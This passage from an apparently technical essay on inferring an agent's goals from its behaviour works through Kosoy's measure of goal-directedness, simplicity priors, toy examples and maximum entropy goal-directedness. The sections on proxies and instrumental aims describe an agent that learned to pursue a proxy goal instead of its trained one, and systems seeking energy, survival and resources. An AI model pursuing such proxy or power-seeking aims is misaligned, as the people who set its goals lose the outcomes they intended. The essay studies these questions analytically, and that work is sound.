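The score distinguishes a working thermostat from a broken one. Suppose a faulty thermostat heats the room at every reading, and each reading matters equally to the goal. It takes the right action at eight of the 16 readings, and about 60 percent of all policies do at least that well. Its score on the temperature goal is therefore only 0.7 bits.

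McGregor and colleagues note that some writers count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others say these devices only behave as if they were. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) holds that most people would not call a thermostat a true agent, because it merely reacts and has no internal process for evaluating alternatives. The net score can't reflect this difference, because it depends only on the policy. But merely reacting is a doubtful reason to deny that a system has a goal. AlphaGo's policy network also merely reacts, yet its goal of winning at Go is far easier to describe than its weights.

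*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, explains the difference better. It considers an animal that looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation is likely to cover all of these behaviours and nothing else, so saying that the animal wants food unifies facts that would otherwise remain separate. This is Bennett's "unity condition". A thermostat fails it because one switch accounts for everything it does. The simplicity baseline applies much the same test, since a goal gets a high net score only if no short program accounts for the behaviour as well.

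Dennett describes how a thermostat could become a more convincing case. The basic mechanism isn't specific to heat and could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if attached to other equipment. He then imagines giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The goal of keeping the room close to 20 degrees still takes 12 bits to describe, but the simplest policy that does as well might now take 500. The net score would be +488 if the observer takes the device's knowledge of the world as given. An observer who also subtracts the bits needed to describe that knowledge would credit the device only for what it infers from the knowledge.

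### An idle agent

A closed clam is as still as a lectern, but Dennett is willing to say that the clam believes there is danger about and won't open until it thinks the danger has passed. The clam differs from the lectern in what it would do at other times. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* makes the related point that behaviour alone can mislead, because something outside a system may be preventing it from acting as it otherwise could.

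Suppose a robot guards a warehouse. On a quiet night, it chooses 20 times whether to move or stay still. On a night with an intruder, it makes that choice 30 other times, and only one sequence of movements and pauses catches the intruder. A complete policy therefore has 50 entries. An observer has watched the robot only on quiet nights and has never seen it move.

There are at least four explanations for why the robot is idle. It may be paralysed, it may have the goal of not moving, it may be content (for instance, because it wants a full battery and is sitting on its charger), or it may be waiting for an intruder. The table gives net scores for the complete policies these explanations imply. It assumes that a simplicity baseline gives "never move" a weight of 2^(−4), and that the sequence that catches the intruder has no pattern.

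| What the robot does over all nights | Goal | Length (bits) | Uniform: net | Simplicity: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot move | Constant goal | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Can move, never does | Constant goal | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Can move, never does | Never move | 6 | +44 | −2 |
| Can move, never does | Full battery, if any movement would drain it | 8 | +42 | −4 |
| Can move, never does | Full battery, if movement makes no difference | 8 | −8 | −8 |
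| Moves only to catch an intruder | Catch intruders | 12 | +18 | about +18 |

A paralysed robot is effectively a rock. But the observer can't tell from the policy that the robot is paralysed, because a robot that can't move and one that never chooses to move do the same thing every night. They differ only in their available policies, which the observer has to find out some other way, such as by checking the motor.

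If a contented robot's battery stays full whatever it does, every policy ties and the score is 0. If any movement would permanently drain the battery, the goal of keeping it full and the goal of not moving rank all policies in the same way. No behaviour in this warehouse can distinguish the two goals, and the goal of not moving is four times as probable only because its description is two bits shorter. An observer could distinguish them by moving the charger to the other side of the room.

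Under the simplicity baseline, a robot that never moves is no more likely to have the goal of staying still than to have no goal. This seems right, because most things that stay still have no such goal. A uniform baseline would make every parked car look as if it were trying to stay still.

The waiting guard gets a positive net score under both baselines, but only if the observer knows what it would do if an intruder came. One way to extend Kosoy's formula to a partial record is to multiply the weight of each goal by the baseline probability of each policy that fits the record, and add up the results for each goal.

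With a uniform baseline, one in 2³⁰ of the policies that fit the quiet nights would catch the intruder, and under the goal of catching intruders such a policy has 2³⁰ times the weight of any other. These factors cancel, so competent guards contribute a total of 1. Incompetent guards, who want to catch intruders but would fail, contribute almost exactly 1 as well. Multiplying the sum of 2 by 2^(−12) for the length of the goal gives 2^(−11), compared with 2^(−2) for the constant goal, so the constant goal is 512 times as probable.

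That ratio would be the same if the observer had never seen the robot, because quiet nights, however many there are, provide no evidence about whether it is a guard. If an intruder comes one night and the robot catches them, the goal of catching intruders becomes about a million times as probable as the constant goal, because their net scores are +18 and −2. If the robot stays on its charger instead, the constant goal becomes 1,024 times as probable.

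Goals are generally hard to infer from a record of behaviour when the situations that would reveal them are rare. Kosoy asks in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* how someone who has observed a person over time can know what that person would do in situations that never arose. A clam opens and closes often enough for an observer to see both, but a person may face the most revealing choices only once or not at all.

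### A human

Unlike the other three cases, a person has both behaviour and values that take many bits to describe. As before, let the shortest program for a person's complete policy take 1,000,000 bits. Suppose that a description of the person's values takes 50,000 bits, that the simplest policy that serves those values equally well takes 400,000, and that the observer takes computation into account and treats the person's beliefs as given. The values then have a net score of about +350,000, compared with about zero for the copying goal and −2 for the constant goal.

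These figures assume that goals explain human behaviour much better than simple rules do. One participant in the online discussion *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* argues that people describe each other in terms of habits and norms, and probably wouldn't also bother with goals and beliefs if habits and norms predicted behaviour well enough. That is some evidence, but people also talk about goals when they don't need to. Dennett recalls an electrician who explained that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground.

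If the figures are roughly right, the contrived goals are no longer the main difficulty. It is harder to rule out goals that resemble the person's values but differ in some detail, and perhaps a few goals with very short descriptions that people also serve quite well, such as leaving descendants.

#### What a finite score leaves open

A person can score highly on a goal without being close to optimal. For example, a person might choose 1,000 times between two options, one healthier than the other, and take the healthier one 900 times. On the other 100 occasions a sweet is in sight, and the person eats it. Very few random policies make at least 900 healthy choices, so the score for health is about 535 bits against a uniform baseline.

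The only optimal policy for some goal would score 1,000 bits. The goal of health falls 465 bits short of this, so any change to the goal that gains those bits and adds fewer than 465 bits to its description will raise the net score.

| Goal | Length (bits) | Score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 20 | 535 | +515 |
| Health, but a sweet whenever one is in sight | 50 | 1,000 | +950 |

The second goal wins by 435 bits. In effect, the weighting concludes that the person isn't weak-willed at all but simply likes sweets.

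The result would be different if the 100 unhealthy choices had no pattern. A goal that made exceptions for those occasions would have to list them, which takes about 464 bits, plus perhaps 10 more to say what the list is for. Its net score would be about +506, slightly below the +515 for plain health. The weighting therefore counts random slips as poor performance but includes systematic ones in the goal. This is a serious weakness when the system is a person, because many human errors, such as anchoring, are systematic.

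Kosoy would resist calling the habit a preference. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that irrational behaviour is interesting because people recognise it as irrational and behave differently once they learn about it. Kosoy concludes that irrationality is better understood as some mixture of limited computation or information, error terms that vanish in the appropriate limit, and random noise. Kosoy also suspects that much of the research on irrational behaviour doesn't replicate.

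A complete policy includes what the person does after learning about the habit, so one can check whether this helps. If the person makes another 1,000 choices after learning about it, again with a sweet in sight on 100 occasions, and picks the healthier option every time, the simple love of sweets gets 100 choices wrong, as many as plain health does. Its description is longer, so health beats it by 30 bits. But a third goal fits all 2,000 choices: health, plus a sweet whenever one is in sight and the person hasn't yet learned about the habit. If this takes 60 bits, its net score is +1,940, compared with about +1,412 for health.

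Most people would say that someone who gives up a habit when told about it never really valued it. Under the simplicity weighting, we would instead infer that the person likes sweets only while unaware of the habit. Including the person's reaction in the policy doesn't correct this inference, because the reaction also has a short description.

#### Mistakes that come from limited resources

The weighting does better with errors that a person could avoid only by thinking more. For example, a chess player might look five moves ahead and miss anything deeper. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking one move further multiplies the work by 30, which adds about 5 bits if each doubling of computing time counts as one bit.

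Suppose the goal of winning takes 40 bits, the search routine 100, and the computing time for five moves 25, so that the player's policy totals 165 bits. Suppose also that no policy with a smaller total plays as well. The score for winning is then about 165, and subtracting the goal's 40 bits gives a net score of +125. A more elaborate goal, such as winning only by combinations of at most five moves, would describe the player's games without any mistakes. But it can't score more than about 165 either, because the player's own 165-bit policy achieves any goal as well as the player does. If this goal takes 55 bits to describe, its net score is +110, so the simpler goal of winning is 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as probable.

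The person who likes sweets could have made healthier choices with a policy no more complex than their own, but the chess player could not have played better without a more complex one. A baseline that counts computation therefore attributes the chess player's mistakes to limited computation, but interprets the other person's mistakes as preferences. It handles the first kind of irrationality on Kosoy's list, which results from limited computation, provided that the person makes good use of the computation they have.

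McGregor and colleagues also suspect that limited rationality is the key to telling natural attributions from contrived ones. In their framework, a policy can be worse than the best possible policy and still be the best for a system with limited memory. They apply this to the absent-minded driver, a standard problem in decision theory about someone who can't remember whether they have already passed an exit. The driver's best policy is to choose partly at random. An observer who overlooked the memory limit would mistake the resulting wrong turns for carelessness.

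#### How much the ambiguity matters

Kosoy expects a utility function to be somewhat ambiguous whenever the measure of agency is finite, as it is for every human. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that presumably only an infinite value would let an observer infer the goal more or less perfectly. Even then, small changes to a few rewards might not affect the best policy, so Kosoy conjectured only that the goal would be unique in the long run. The conjecture is false as stated, though Kosoy thinks other versions might be true.

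Kosoy suspects that an arbitrary choice between the remaining candidates would be good enough, or perhaps a choice that avoids risk. The sweets example suggests that the choice matters more than this, because a helper that pursues health will hide the sweets and one that pursues the other goal will put them on the table. A cautious helper could act only where the two goals agree, but the person already chooses well on those 900 occasions, so the helper can improve nothing unless it has options that the person lacks. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges a similar problem, that errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively.

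Dennett expects this kind of ambiguity. He argues that when people hold contradictory beliefs or deceive themselves, there is no fact about exactly what they believe and want, and two interpretations may be equally good and better than any other. He adds that radically different interpretations of a human being are not a practical worry. The net score partly supports this. In the invented figures, contrived goals score hundreds of thousands of bits lower than a person's values, while a goal with one extra taste can score as high or higher. But small differences between goals can matter a great deal to someone who acts on them.

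*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* describes Armstrong's machine without empathy, which concludes that people are fully rational. Kosoy's weighting also tends towards this conclusion, because it gives more weight to a goal that treats each regular mistake as something the person wanted, so long as the mistake has a short description.

A more basic objection is that people have no utility function at all. Kosoy replies that the sun's centre of mass isn't perfectly well defined either, since it is unclear which particles belong to the sun, yet astronomers use the concept without trouble. Anyone who asks whether a machine is good for people already assumes that people have more or less definite values. If people consist of several agents, or their preferences change over time, Kosoy would extend the theory only after the simple version had clearly failed. Starting with the simple version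 is reasonable, but the analogy with the sun seems optimistic. Astronomers who disagree about a few particles will still nearly agree on the sun's centre, whereas two observers who disagree about one bias may give opposite advice.

### What the four cases have in common

The net score is a better guide to whether a system has a goal than to what the goal is. With a simplicity baseline, it gives results that few people would dispute: no goal in the rock or in a robot that never moves, barely one in the thermostat, and a great deal of purpose in a person, if the invented lengths are roughly right.

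To go further, an observer needs information that the recorded behaviour doesn't contain, and some of it is easier to get than the rest. A mechanic can check whether the robot's motor works, and the robot's owner can stage a break-in to see how it responds. The thermostat's status depends on the baseline, a choice of method that the observer can defend with reasons. The person is the hardest case, because even an observer who knew what the person would do in every possible situation would still have to decide whether eating the sweets reflected a preference or a mistake.

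## Simple but unintended goals

Health with an exception for sweets overtook plain health because it fitted the person's behaviour more exactly. A goal can also overtake the intended one while fitting the behaviour less exactly, provided that its description is short enough. Write g(U) for the score of the observed policy on the intended goal U. A rival U′ has the higher net score exactly when

K(U) − K(U′) > g(U) − g(U′).

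The left side is how many bits shorter the rival's description is, and the right side is how many bits lower its score is. Both sides are negative for rivals that are longer and fit better, such as the sweets goal.

### The east gate

Suppose the 20-junction maze has an east gate on the path to the exit, just before the last of the 15 junctions that matter. A system passes the gate if it makes the first 14 necessary turns. The goal "pass the east gate" takes 6 bits to describe, two fewer than "reach the exit".

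| Goal | Length (bits) | Policies that do at least as well | Score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the east gate | 6 | 64 | 14 | +8 |
| Reach the exit | 8 | 32 | 15 | +7 |

The gate goal saves two bits and loses one, so it is twice as probable as the exit goal. The exit goal had about 99.8 percent of the weight against the four contrived goals in the original table, but adding the gate goal cuts its share to a third.

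The only evidence against the gate goal is that the system turned the right way after passing the gate. A system with only the gate goal would turn that way half the time, so the turn provides one bit of evidence against that goal, which is less than the two-bit advantage it started with.

A longer maze doesn't help if the gate again comes just before the last junction that matters. With 40 junctions, 30 of which matter, the gate goal leads +23 to +22. Watching several mazes helps, because the system makes the turn after the gate every time. Over n mazes like the original, the exit goal has a net score of 15n − 8 and the gate goal has 14n − 6. They tie after two mazes, and the exit goal leads from the third onwards.

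A maze with the gate and the exit on different routes distinguishes the goals much faster. Suppose the second maze has this layout and the system goes to the exit. The exit goal's net score is 30 − 8 = +22. The system has passed the gate in only one of the two mazes. A random policy does as well if it passes the gate in either maze, which has a probability of about 2^(−13). The gate goal's net score is therefore 13 − 6 = +7, and the exit goal is 32,768 times as probable.

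A simpler rival can save at most the full length of the intended goal's description, so it cannot win if it loses more bits of score than that. For the exit goal, the limit is 8 bits. In the invented figures for a person, the values took 50,000 bits to describe, so a rival of 1,000 bits could lose nearly 49,000 bits of score and still win. Complicated goals are therefore much easier for a simple rival to beat than short ones are.

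### Proxies

A proxy is something that usually accompanies the goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. It received a reward if and only if it collected the coin, but it learned to go to the end of the level instead. During training, reaching the end of the level also meant collecting the coin, but afterwards the agent could do one without the other.

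Someone who infers a goal from behaviour has the same difficulty. Suppose there are a thousand levels, each with ten left-or-right choices, and the coin is at the end of every level except one. In each level, only one sequence of choices reaches the coin and only one reaches the end. If the system takes the coin in all thousand levels, the coin goal scores 10,000 bits against a uniform baseline. The proxy goal of reaching the end scores about 9,980, because the system misses the end in one level and a random policy could do equally well by missing it in any one of the thousand. The proxy then scores higher once description length is subtracted only if the coin goal takes more than 20 extra bits to describe.

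An observer with the complete policy can therefore tell the goals apart, even though the level that distinguishes them is rare. If the system had gone to the end of that level and left the coin behind, the observer would correctly conclude that its goal was to reach the end. But someone who has watched only a hundred levels has probably never seen that level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that when situations that distinguish a proxy from the true goal are rare enough, an agent that pursues the proxy can come close to the best possible average reward. Training that aims only for a high average can then leave the proxy in place. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the training situations are ambiguous between the training goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that competently pursues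 the different goal in new situations.

How much harm a proxy does depends on where someone acts on it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is "hackable" if it and the true goal rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. In the original maze, the gate isn't hackable as a proxy for the exit, because every policy that reaches the exit also passes the gate. It is still a poor substitute, because half of the 64 policies that pass the gate miss the exit, and a helper that cared only about the gate would have no reason to avoid them. In a maze where the gate and the exit lie on different routes, the proxy becomes hackable, and a helper that pursues the gate moves away from the exit.

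### Energy, survival and money

Some aims are useful for almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes a formulation that lists survival, resource acquisition and technological development. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that in Atari games, avoiding death helps both a player who wants to finish the game and one who is only curious.

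Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, compares a machine that maximises paperclips with one that maximises staples. Both would harness energy, perhaps from the stars, and they would behave alike for a long time before the relevant difference appeared in what they manufacture. Taylor proposes measuring a system's intelligence by how well it tends to achieve shared aims such as harnessing energy, and only then asking what else distinguishes equally intelligent systems.

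To an observer, the shared aim can seem more probable than the final goal. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 two-way choices. The first 990 determine how much energy it collects, and the last ten determine what it builds. It always chooses the option that yields the most paperclips. "Collect energy" takes 20 bits to describe, and "make paperclips" takes 35 because the description must include a paperclip's shape. The energy goal has a net score of 990 − 20 = +970, and the paperclip goal has 1,000 − 35 = +965, so the energy goal is 32 times as probable. If 30 choices instead of ten had determined what the machine builds, for a total of 1,020, the paperclip goal would have a net score of +985 and be about 33,000 times as probable as the energy goal.

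The energy goal can be more probable than any other single goal and still be unlikely. Before the machine starts building, the goals of making paperclips, staples or any other product explain its behaviour about equally well. Suppose there are about a million (2²⁰) such goals, each 15 bits longer than the energy goal. Each is then 32,768 times less probable than the energy goal, but together they are 32 times more probable. An observer at that stage should conclude that the machine is probably gathering energy to serve some other goal, which nobody can yet identify.

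The energy goal's advantage comes from the simplicity prior. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) instead draws utility functions at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over another. An observer who started from this distribution would have no reason to prefer outcomes that are easy to describe. The paper also gives the constant goal a probability of zero, on the grounds that a system with that goal hardly counts as an agent.

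An instrumental aim scores worse as an explanation of a system's behaviour whenever the system sacrifices it for something else. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that most people sometimes pursue money, but far fewer rob banks for it. If money were a person's final goal, many ordinary decisions, such as taking a holiday or giving a present, would be mistakes.

An observer who lacks the right concepts can also mistake a means for an end. Taylor imagines an observer who knows only Newtonian physics watching a system that builds quantum computers. With no concept of a quantum computer, the observer sees a system that appears to strongly prefer certain peculiar arrangements of matter. If the system uses the computers to plan, a simplicity prior written in Newtonian terms makes the observer more likely to mistake this tool for a goal.

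### Coarser goals and reproductive fitness

A coarser goal can also score higher when an important detail has rarely made a difference. Suppose someone shops for a family in which one child is allergic to peanuts. "Buy good, cheap food" describes most of what they do, and adding "without peanuts" takes 12 more bits. If the shopper has faced only five choices between two equally good and cheap foods, one with peanuts and one without, the detail raises the score by five bits. The coarser goal then scores seven bits higher and is 128 times as probable. After 20 such choices, the detailed goal would score eight bits higher.

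The net score doesn't reflect the consequences of the observer getting the detail wrong. A 12-bit detail about the colour of the packaging would need as many choices to justify it as a 12-bit detail that keeps a child alive. A helper that acted on the coarser goal would usually shop well, but it would buy peanuts whenever they were a little cheaper.

Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and the goal "leave many descendants" is far easier to describe than human values. Suppose that goal takes 100 bits to describe. With the earlier figures, a person's values take 50,000 bits and score 400,000, so reproductive fitness would win if it scored above 350,100.

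Whether the person's values have the higher net score depends on how complex a policy must be to leave as many descendants as the person does. A policy that omits interests such as music, friendship and justice might leave just as many and would presumably be simpler. The person's values score higher only if omitting those interests makes the policy more than 49,900 bits simpler, and nobody knows the real numbers.

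Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this rival when considering research that treats biases as a sensible use of limited computation. In theory, one could redefine many biases as the best a limited mind can do in our ancestors' environments. They object that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they say is "certainly not the case".

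They don't argue for that last claim, but it is easy to support. Many people use contraception knowing what it does, and learning about evolution doesn't make them stop. Kosoy suggests that people change irrational behaviour once they recognise it, and by that test contraception isn't a mistake. An observer could still attribute the goal of fitness to people by assuming that they hold beliefs suited to an ancestral world without contraceptives. Those beliefs would take many bits to describe, because in every other respect people act as though they know what contraceptives are for.

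### Kosoy's conjecture that intelligence fixes the goal

All these rivals win by small margins or with invented numbers, so one might hope that they disappear when a system is intelligent enough. In 2020, Kosoy conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined beliefs and utility functions. The formal version uses goal-directed intelligence, the measure that penalises computation. It says that for every goal U and beliefs ζ with finite penalties, and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a level g with the following property. If a policy has an intelligence of at least g with respect to U and ζ, and also with respect to some other goal and beliefs, then

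E(U | π̃) ≥ E(U | π*) − ε,

where π* is any optimal policy for U and ζ, π̃ is any optimal policy for the other pair, and both expected utilities use the beliefs ζ. In other words, someone who adopted the wrong explanation and acted on it perfectly would lose at most ε by the standard of the right one.

The conjecture is somewhat plausible at first. A finite penalty on beliefs requires the system to treat every environment in the standard prior as possible, including mazes where the gate and the exit are far apart. A system that is very good at reaching exits would head for the exit in those mazes too, which would count against the gate goal. But Kosoy soon wrote that the formal statement was probably false, though a different version might work.

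A reader separately objected that the conjecture, even if true, wouldn't show that anyone can infer U from behaviour, because two different goals could have the same optimal policy. Kosoy answered that the purpose is to produce behaviour that is good for U, not necessarily to recover U. If the observed policy is optimal, copying it is enough. Kosoy hoped for a stronger result, in which an observer watches a policy that is the best possible with limited computation and then produces one that is the best possible with more.

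Kosoy's distinction is sound, and work on inverse reinforcement learning supports it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 result that a learner can transfer what it has inferred to a new environment without fully identifying the reward. The result requires observations from environments whose transition probabilities are linearly independent, which roughly means that none of them is a mixture of the others. Any differences between goals that such observations leave unresolved are harmless. The difference between the gate and the exit does matter, because a helper that could lift the system over the walls would have to know at which of the two to put it down.

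### Actions the agent never takes

Kosoy tried again with a cleaner case in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. The observer knows that the system's beliefs are Solomonoff's prior, and the system follows the best policy for some computable goal. Kosoy conjectured that the goal is then unique in the long run. Formally, the conjecture is that any two goals with the same best policy are *locally equivalent*: every infinite history has an initial stretch such that, for all histories that share it, one goal equals the other multiplied by a positive factor, plus a constant.

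A reader asked about a Go program whose winning strategy would presumably stay the same if some weird position far from normal play were worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false" and gave a simple counterexample. Any goal with values between 0 and 1 can be changed to 0 everywhere after some action that the agent never takes. The agent still has no reason to take that action, because the change can't make its results better.

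Suppose an agent could take a ferry to an island but always stays on the mainland, where it can achieve more. Staying is optimal under a goal that values events on the island in the usual way, and also under an altered goal that gives every history with a ferry trip a value of 0. The two goals differ in which actions are optimal if a storm strands the agent on the island, because nothing there matters under the altered goal. The altered goal takes only a few more bits to describe, so the simplicity prior favours the original only slightly.

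*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal parallel for agents that choose partly at random but favour better actions. For a fixed environment and starting point, behaviour determines the rewards up to two kinds of change: shaping terms, which cancel along any path, and changes to the rewards for events that the optimal policy reaches with probability zero. If the list of actions is finite, such an agent sometimes takes each of them, so it would sometimes take the ferry, and its behaviour on the island would show whether it cared about anything there. Kosoy's counterexample therefore requires an agent that never takes a worse action by chance.

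Kosoy listed four possible repairs:

- Let the utility depend only on observations and not on actions. Solomonoff's prior leaves every environment possible, so any observation might follow any action, and the agent can't rule out an observation just by avoiding an action.
- Use "instrumental" reward functions, which assign rewards according to how the environment would respond to everything the agent could do from then on.
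- Compare the goals only on histories that the policy can produce. Kosoy warned that this might be too weak for a machine meant to pursue a person's goals better than the person does. Such a machine would presumably do things the person never does.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would not take, such as the ferry trip. Kosoy didn't see how to extend this to agents of finite intelligence.

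Restricting what a goal can depend on has some precedent. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, when a reward depends only on the state, behaviour determines it up to an added constant, as long as the environment's transition probabilities meet a certain condition.

However, another commenter found a counterexample to the repair that uses only observations. Suppose a lamp shows green or red at each step, and let k be the number of greens before the first red. The first goal is 1 − 2^(−k) and the second is 1 − 3^(−k), and both equal 1 if the lamp never turns red. The agent has two actions and is at least 75 percent sure that one makes the lamp green and the other makes it red. Always choosing the green action is then optimal for both goals. But each additional green halves the remaining distance to 1 under the first goal and cuts it to a third under the second, so no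 single rescaling makes the goals equal near the history in which the lamp stays green forever.

Both goals are quite ordinary. Give the agent one point for each green until the first red, and discount later points by a factor γ per step. After normalisation, the total is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1)) = 1 − γ^k,

so the goals differ only in patience, with γ equal to 1/2 or 1/3. A machine with two internal states, "no red yet" and "red", can calculate the points. Kosoy's version with limited computation already requires utilities that a finite-state machine can define, and this requirement wouldn't exclude either goal.

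The difference matters once the agent has other options. For example, it may have to choose between exactly one green and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of green forever and a 40 percent chance of immediate red. The gamble is worth 0.6 under both goals. One green is worth 1/2 to the more patient agent and 2/3 to the less patient one, so only the more patient agent should gamble.

The commenter acknowledged that "always choose green" is a very simple policy, whereas Kosoy was mainly interested in agents of infinite intelligence. The commenter suspected that the same problem affects those agents but found it hard to construct an example. Extreme intelligence might therefore still determine an agent's goal in some sense, but no one has proved a precise version of this claim.

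### What a more capable system reveals

The beliefs of a more capable system are easier to infer. *General agents contain world models* (2025) studies agents that can pursue many different goals on request, including goals that offer a choice between several long sequences of steps. An agent that rarely fails will choose the sequence most likely to succeed, so its choices reveal the probabilities it acts on. The error in these estimates is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n measures how long the goals are. If an agent can handle goals 100 times as long, its probabilities can therefore be estimated about ten times as precisely.

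But this method works because the experimenter chooses the goals. An observer who has only the agent's behaviour can't fully determine even its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on what an agent might do after its environment changes, and these bounds cover every behaviour consistent with the data.

More capability helps to identify a system's goal if the system uses it for something that only that goal rewards. A machine that can shape its paperclips in finer detail provides more evidence that it wants paperclips. If it uses its capability only to collect energy more efficiently, this is equally strong evidence for an energy goal and a paperclip goal. One of Taylor's readers expected that as systems come to control more of their surroundings, the things they can control overlap more and their capabilities converge. An observer might then have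 to wait longer to see how their goals differ.

More capable systems also may not have more definite goals. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observes that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet but pursue inconsistent, changing goals and constantly sabotage themselves. He adds that when the language models of the time behaved unexpectedly, it was almost never because they were pursuing a clearly defined goal. This doesn't refute Kosoy's conjecture, because Kosoy's measure gives a high value only to systems whose behaviour some simple goal explains well. A brilliant but incoherent system would have a low value, so the conjecture would apply to fewer of the systems that people call intelligent.

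### Choosing environments that separate the rivals

New environments help when the rival goals would lead to different actions there. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, in its setting, an observer needs at least two experts in sufficiently different environments to identify the reward, or one expert who adapts as the environment changes over time. The proof assumes experts who are optimal apart from a standard kind of randomness. Real people don't fit this model, a limitation noted in the paper.

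The choice of environment can matter more than the amount of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. Teaching in the first yields a reward that works in both, but teaching only in the second leaves several rewards possible, even with unlimited feedback, and some of them fail in the first. Similarly, each maze with the gate on the way to the exit is less informative than one with the gate on a different route, however many mazes are used.

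An observer can look for such environments deliberately. Amin and Singh give a greedy algorithm that picks each new environment to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and in a simple maze it did much better than methods that use one environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* applies a similar idea to training. The aim is to minimise the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible performance in any situation, rather than to maximise average reward, so a rare level with the coin in an unusual place counts as much as a common one. The paper proves that approximately achieving this aim protects against proxies. In experiments, existing methods based on it were better than ordinary training at preventing proxies, but they still sometimes failed.

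An experimenter could test the agent on the mainland by closing the mainland and seeing what the agent does on the island. Offering the lamp's owner the gamble would reveal how patient the owner is. No such test can show whether someone who eats every sweet in sight wants to eat them all or is failing to resist them.

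## Other ways to exclude contrived goals

Kosoy's weighting allows every goal and relies on description length to give contrived ones less weight. An observer could instead rule out certain kinds of goals entirely, or start from assumptions about what people want and the mistakes they make. Both require information that the observer can't get from behaviour alone.

### Goals that depend only on outcomes

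Requiring a goal to depend only on what actions lead to excludes the copying goal, which rewards each action for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues build this restriction into their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They say that every measure of goal-directedness needs some way to exclude goals that fit only one policy, and they mention a penalty on complicated goals, which is Kosoy's method, as the alternative.

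MEG expresses how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than the assumption that it acts at random. In their example, a mouse stands between two places, one of which has cheese. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves left or right. To calculate the MEG of getting the cheese, an observer takes three steps:

1. For each expected utility that a mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies are models of mice with every level of skill.
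2. Choose the model that best predicts the real mouse.
3. Subtract the accuracy of a uniformly random policy's predictions.

In symbols,

MEG(π | U) = max E_π[ Σ (log m(d) − log(1/n)) ],

where the maximum is over the models m, the sum is over the system's decisions d, and n is the number of options at each decision. For a single decision, a model picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility and β sets how rational the model is. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time has a MEG of 0.19 nats. One that always does has 0.69 nats, or one bit.

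An observer who doesn't know the goal can supply a class of utility functions and take the highest MEG of any function in it. Or the observer can name target variables and allow every utility function of those variables. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, just three goals remain: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it, and not caring.

Suppose the system in the maze with twenty junctions chooses its whole list of turns at once. The table gives the MEG, in bits, of the patternless policy that reaches the exit and of a policy that turns into the first dead end.

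| Target variable | Reaches the exit | Turns into the first dead end |
|---|---|---|
| The weather outside | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the system reaches the exit | 15 | almost 0 |
| Where the system ends up | 15 | 1 |
| The list of turns | 20 | 20 |

Reaching the exit gives 15 bits, the same as the score against a uniform baseline. The copying goal isn't available in the first three rows, so the patternless policy gets no credit for its five free turns. In the last row, the copying goal is available and every list of turns gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that it makes little sense to measure a language model's MEG for the text it writes, because the text consists of its actions. MEG can also be misleadingly low if a system pursues a goal the observer didn't think to include.

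### What MEG rules out

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for a uniformly random policy and reaches its maximum for a policy that is the only optimal one. MEG is also zero for any goal the system can't affect. By the same reasoning, the constant goal has a MEG of zero, because its only model is the uniformly random policy.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that shifting or rescaling a goal, even by a negative factor, leaves its MEG unchanged, so a goal and its reverse always have the same MEG. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that it chills the room whenever the temperature drops. If the thermostat takes the worst possible action at every reading, it has the maximum MEG for keeping the room close to 20 degrees. MacDermott and colleagues mention a correction that makes MEG negative for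 policies that do worse than random. This would favour the original goal over its reverse, but the correction relies on the same assumption as Kosoy's score, that systems do better than chance at their goals.

They also prove that if a system's actions influence an outcome only through certain intermediate variables, its MEG for those variables is at least as high as for the outcome. A system that is goal-directed towards next week's events must therefore also be goal-directed towards tomorrow's. This makes goal-directedness easier to detect, but an observer who picks the variables with the highest MEG may mistake a means for an end.

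### Experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and receives 10 points in the top right corner. It loses 10 points on the cliff squares along the top row and 1 point anywhere else. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The researchers calculated MEG for the true goal and trained a small neural network to find the goal defined over squares with the highest MEG.

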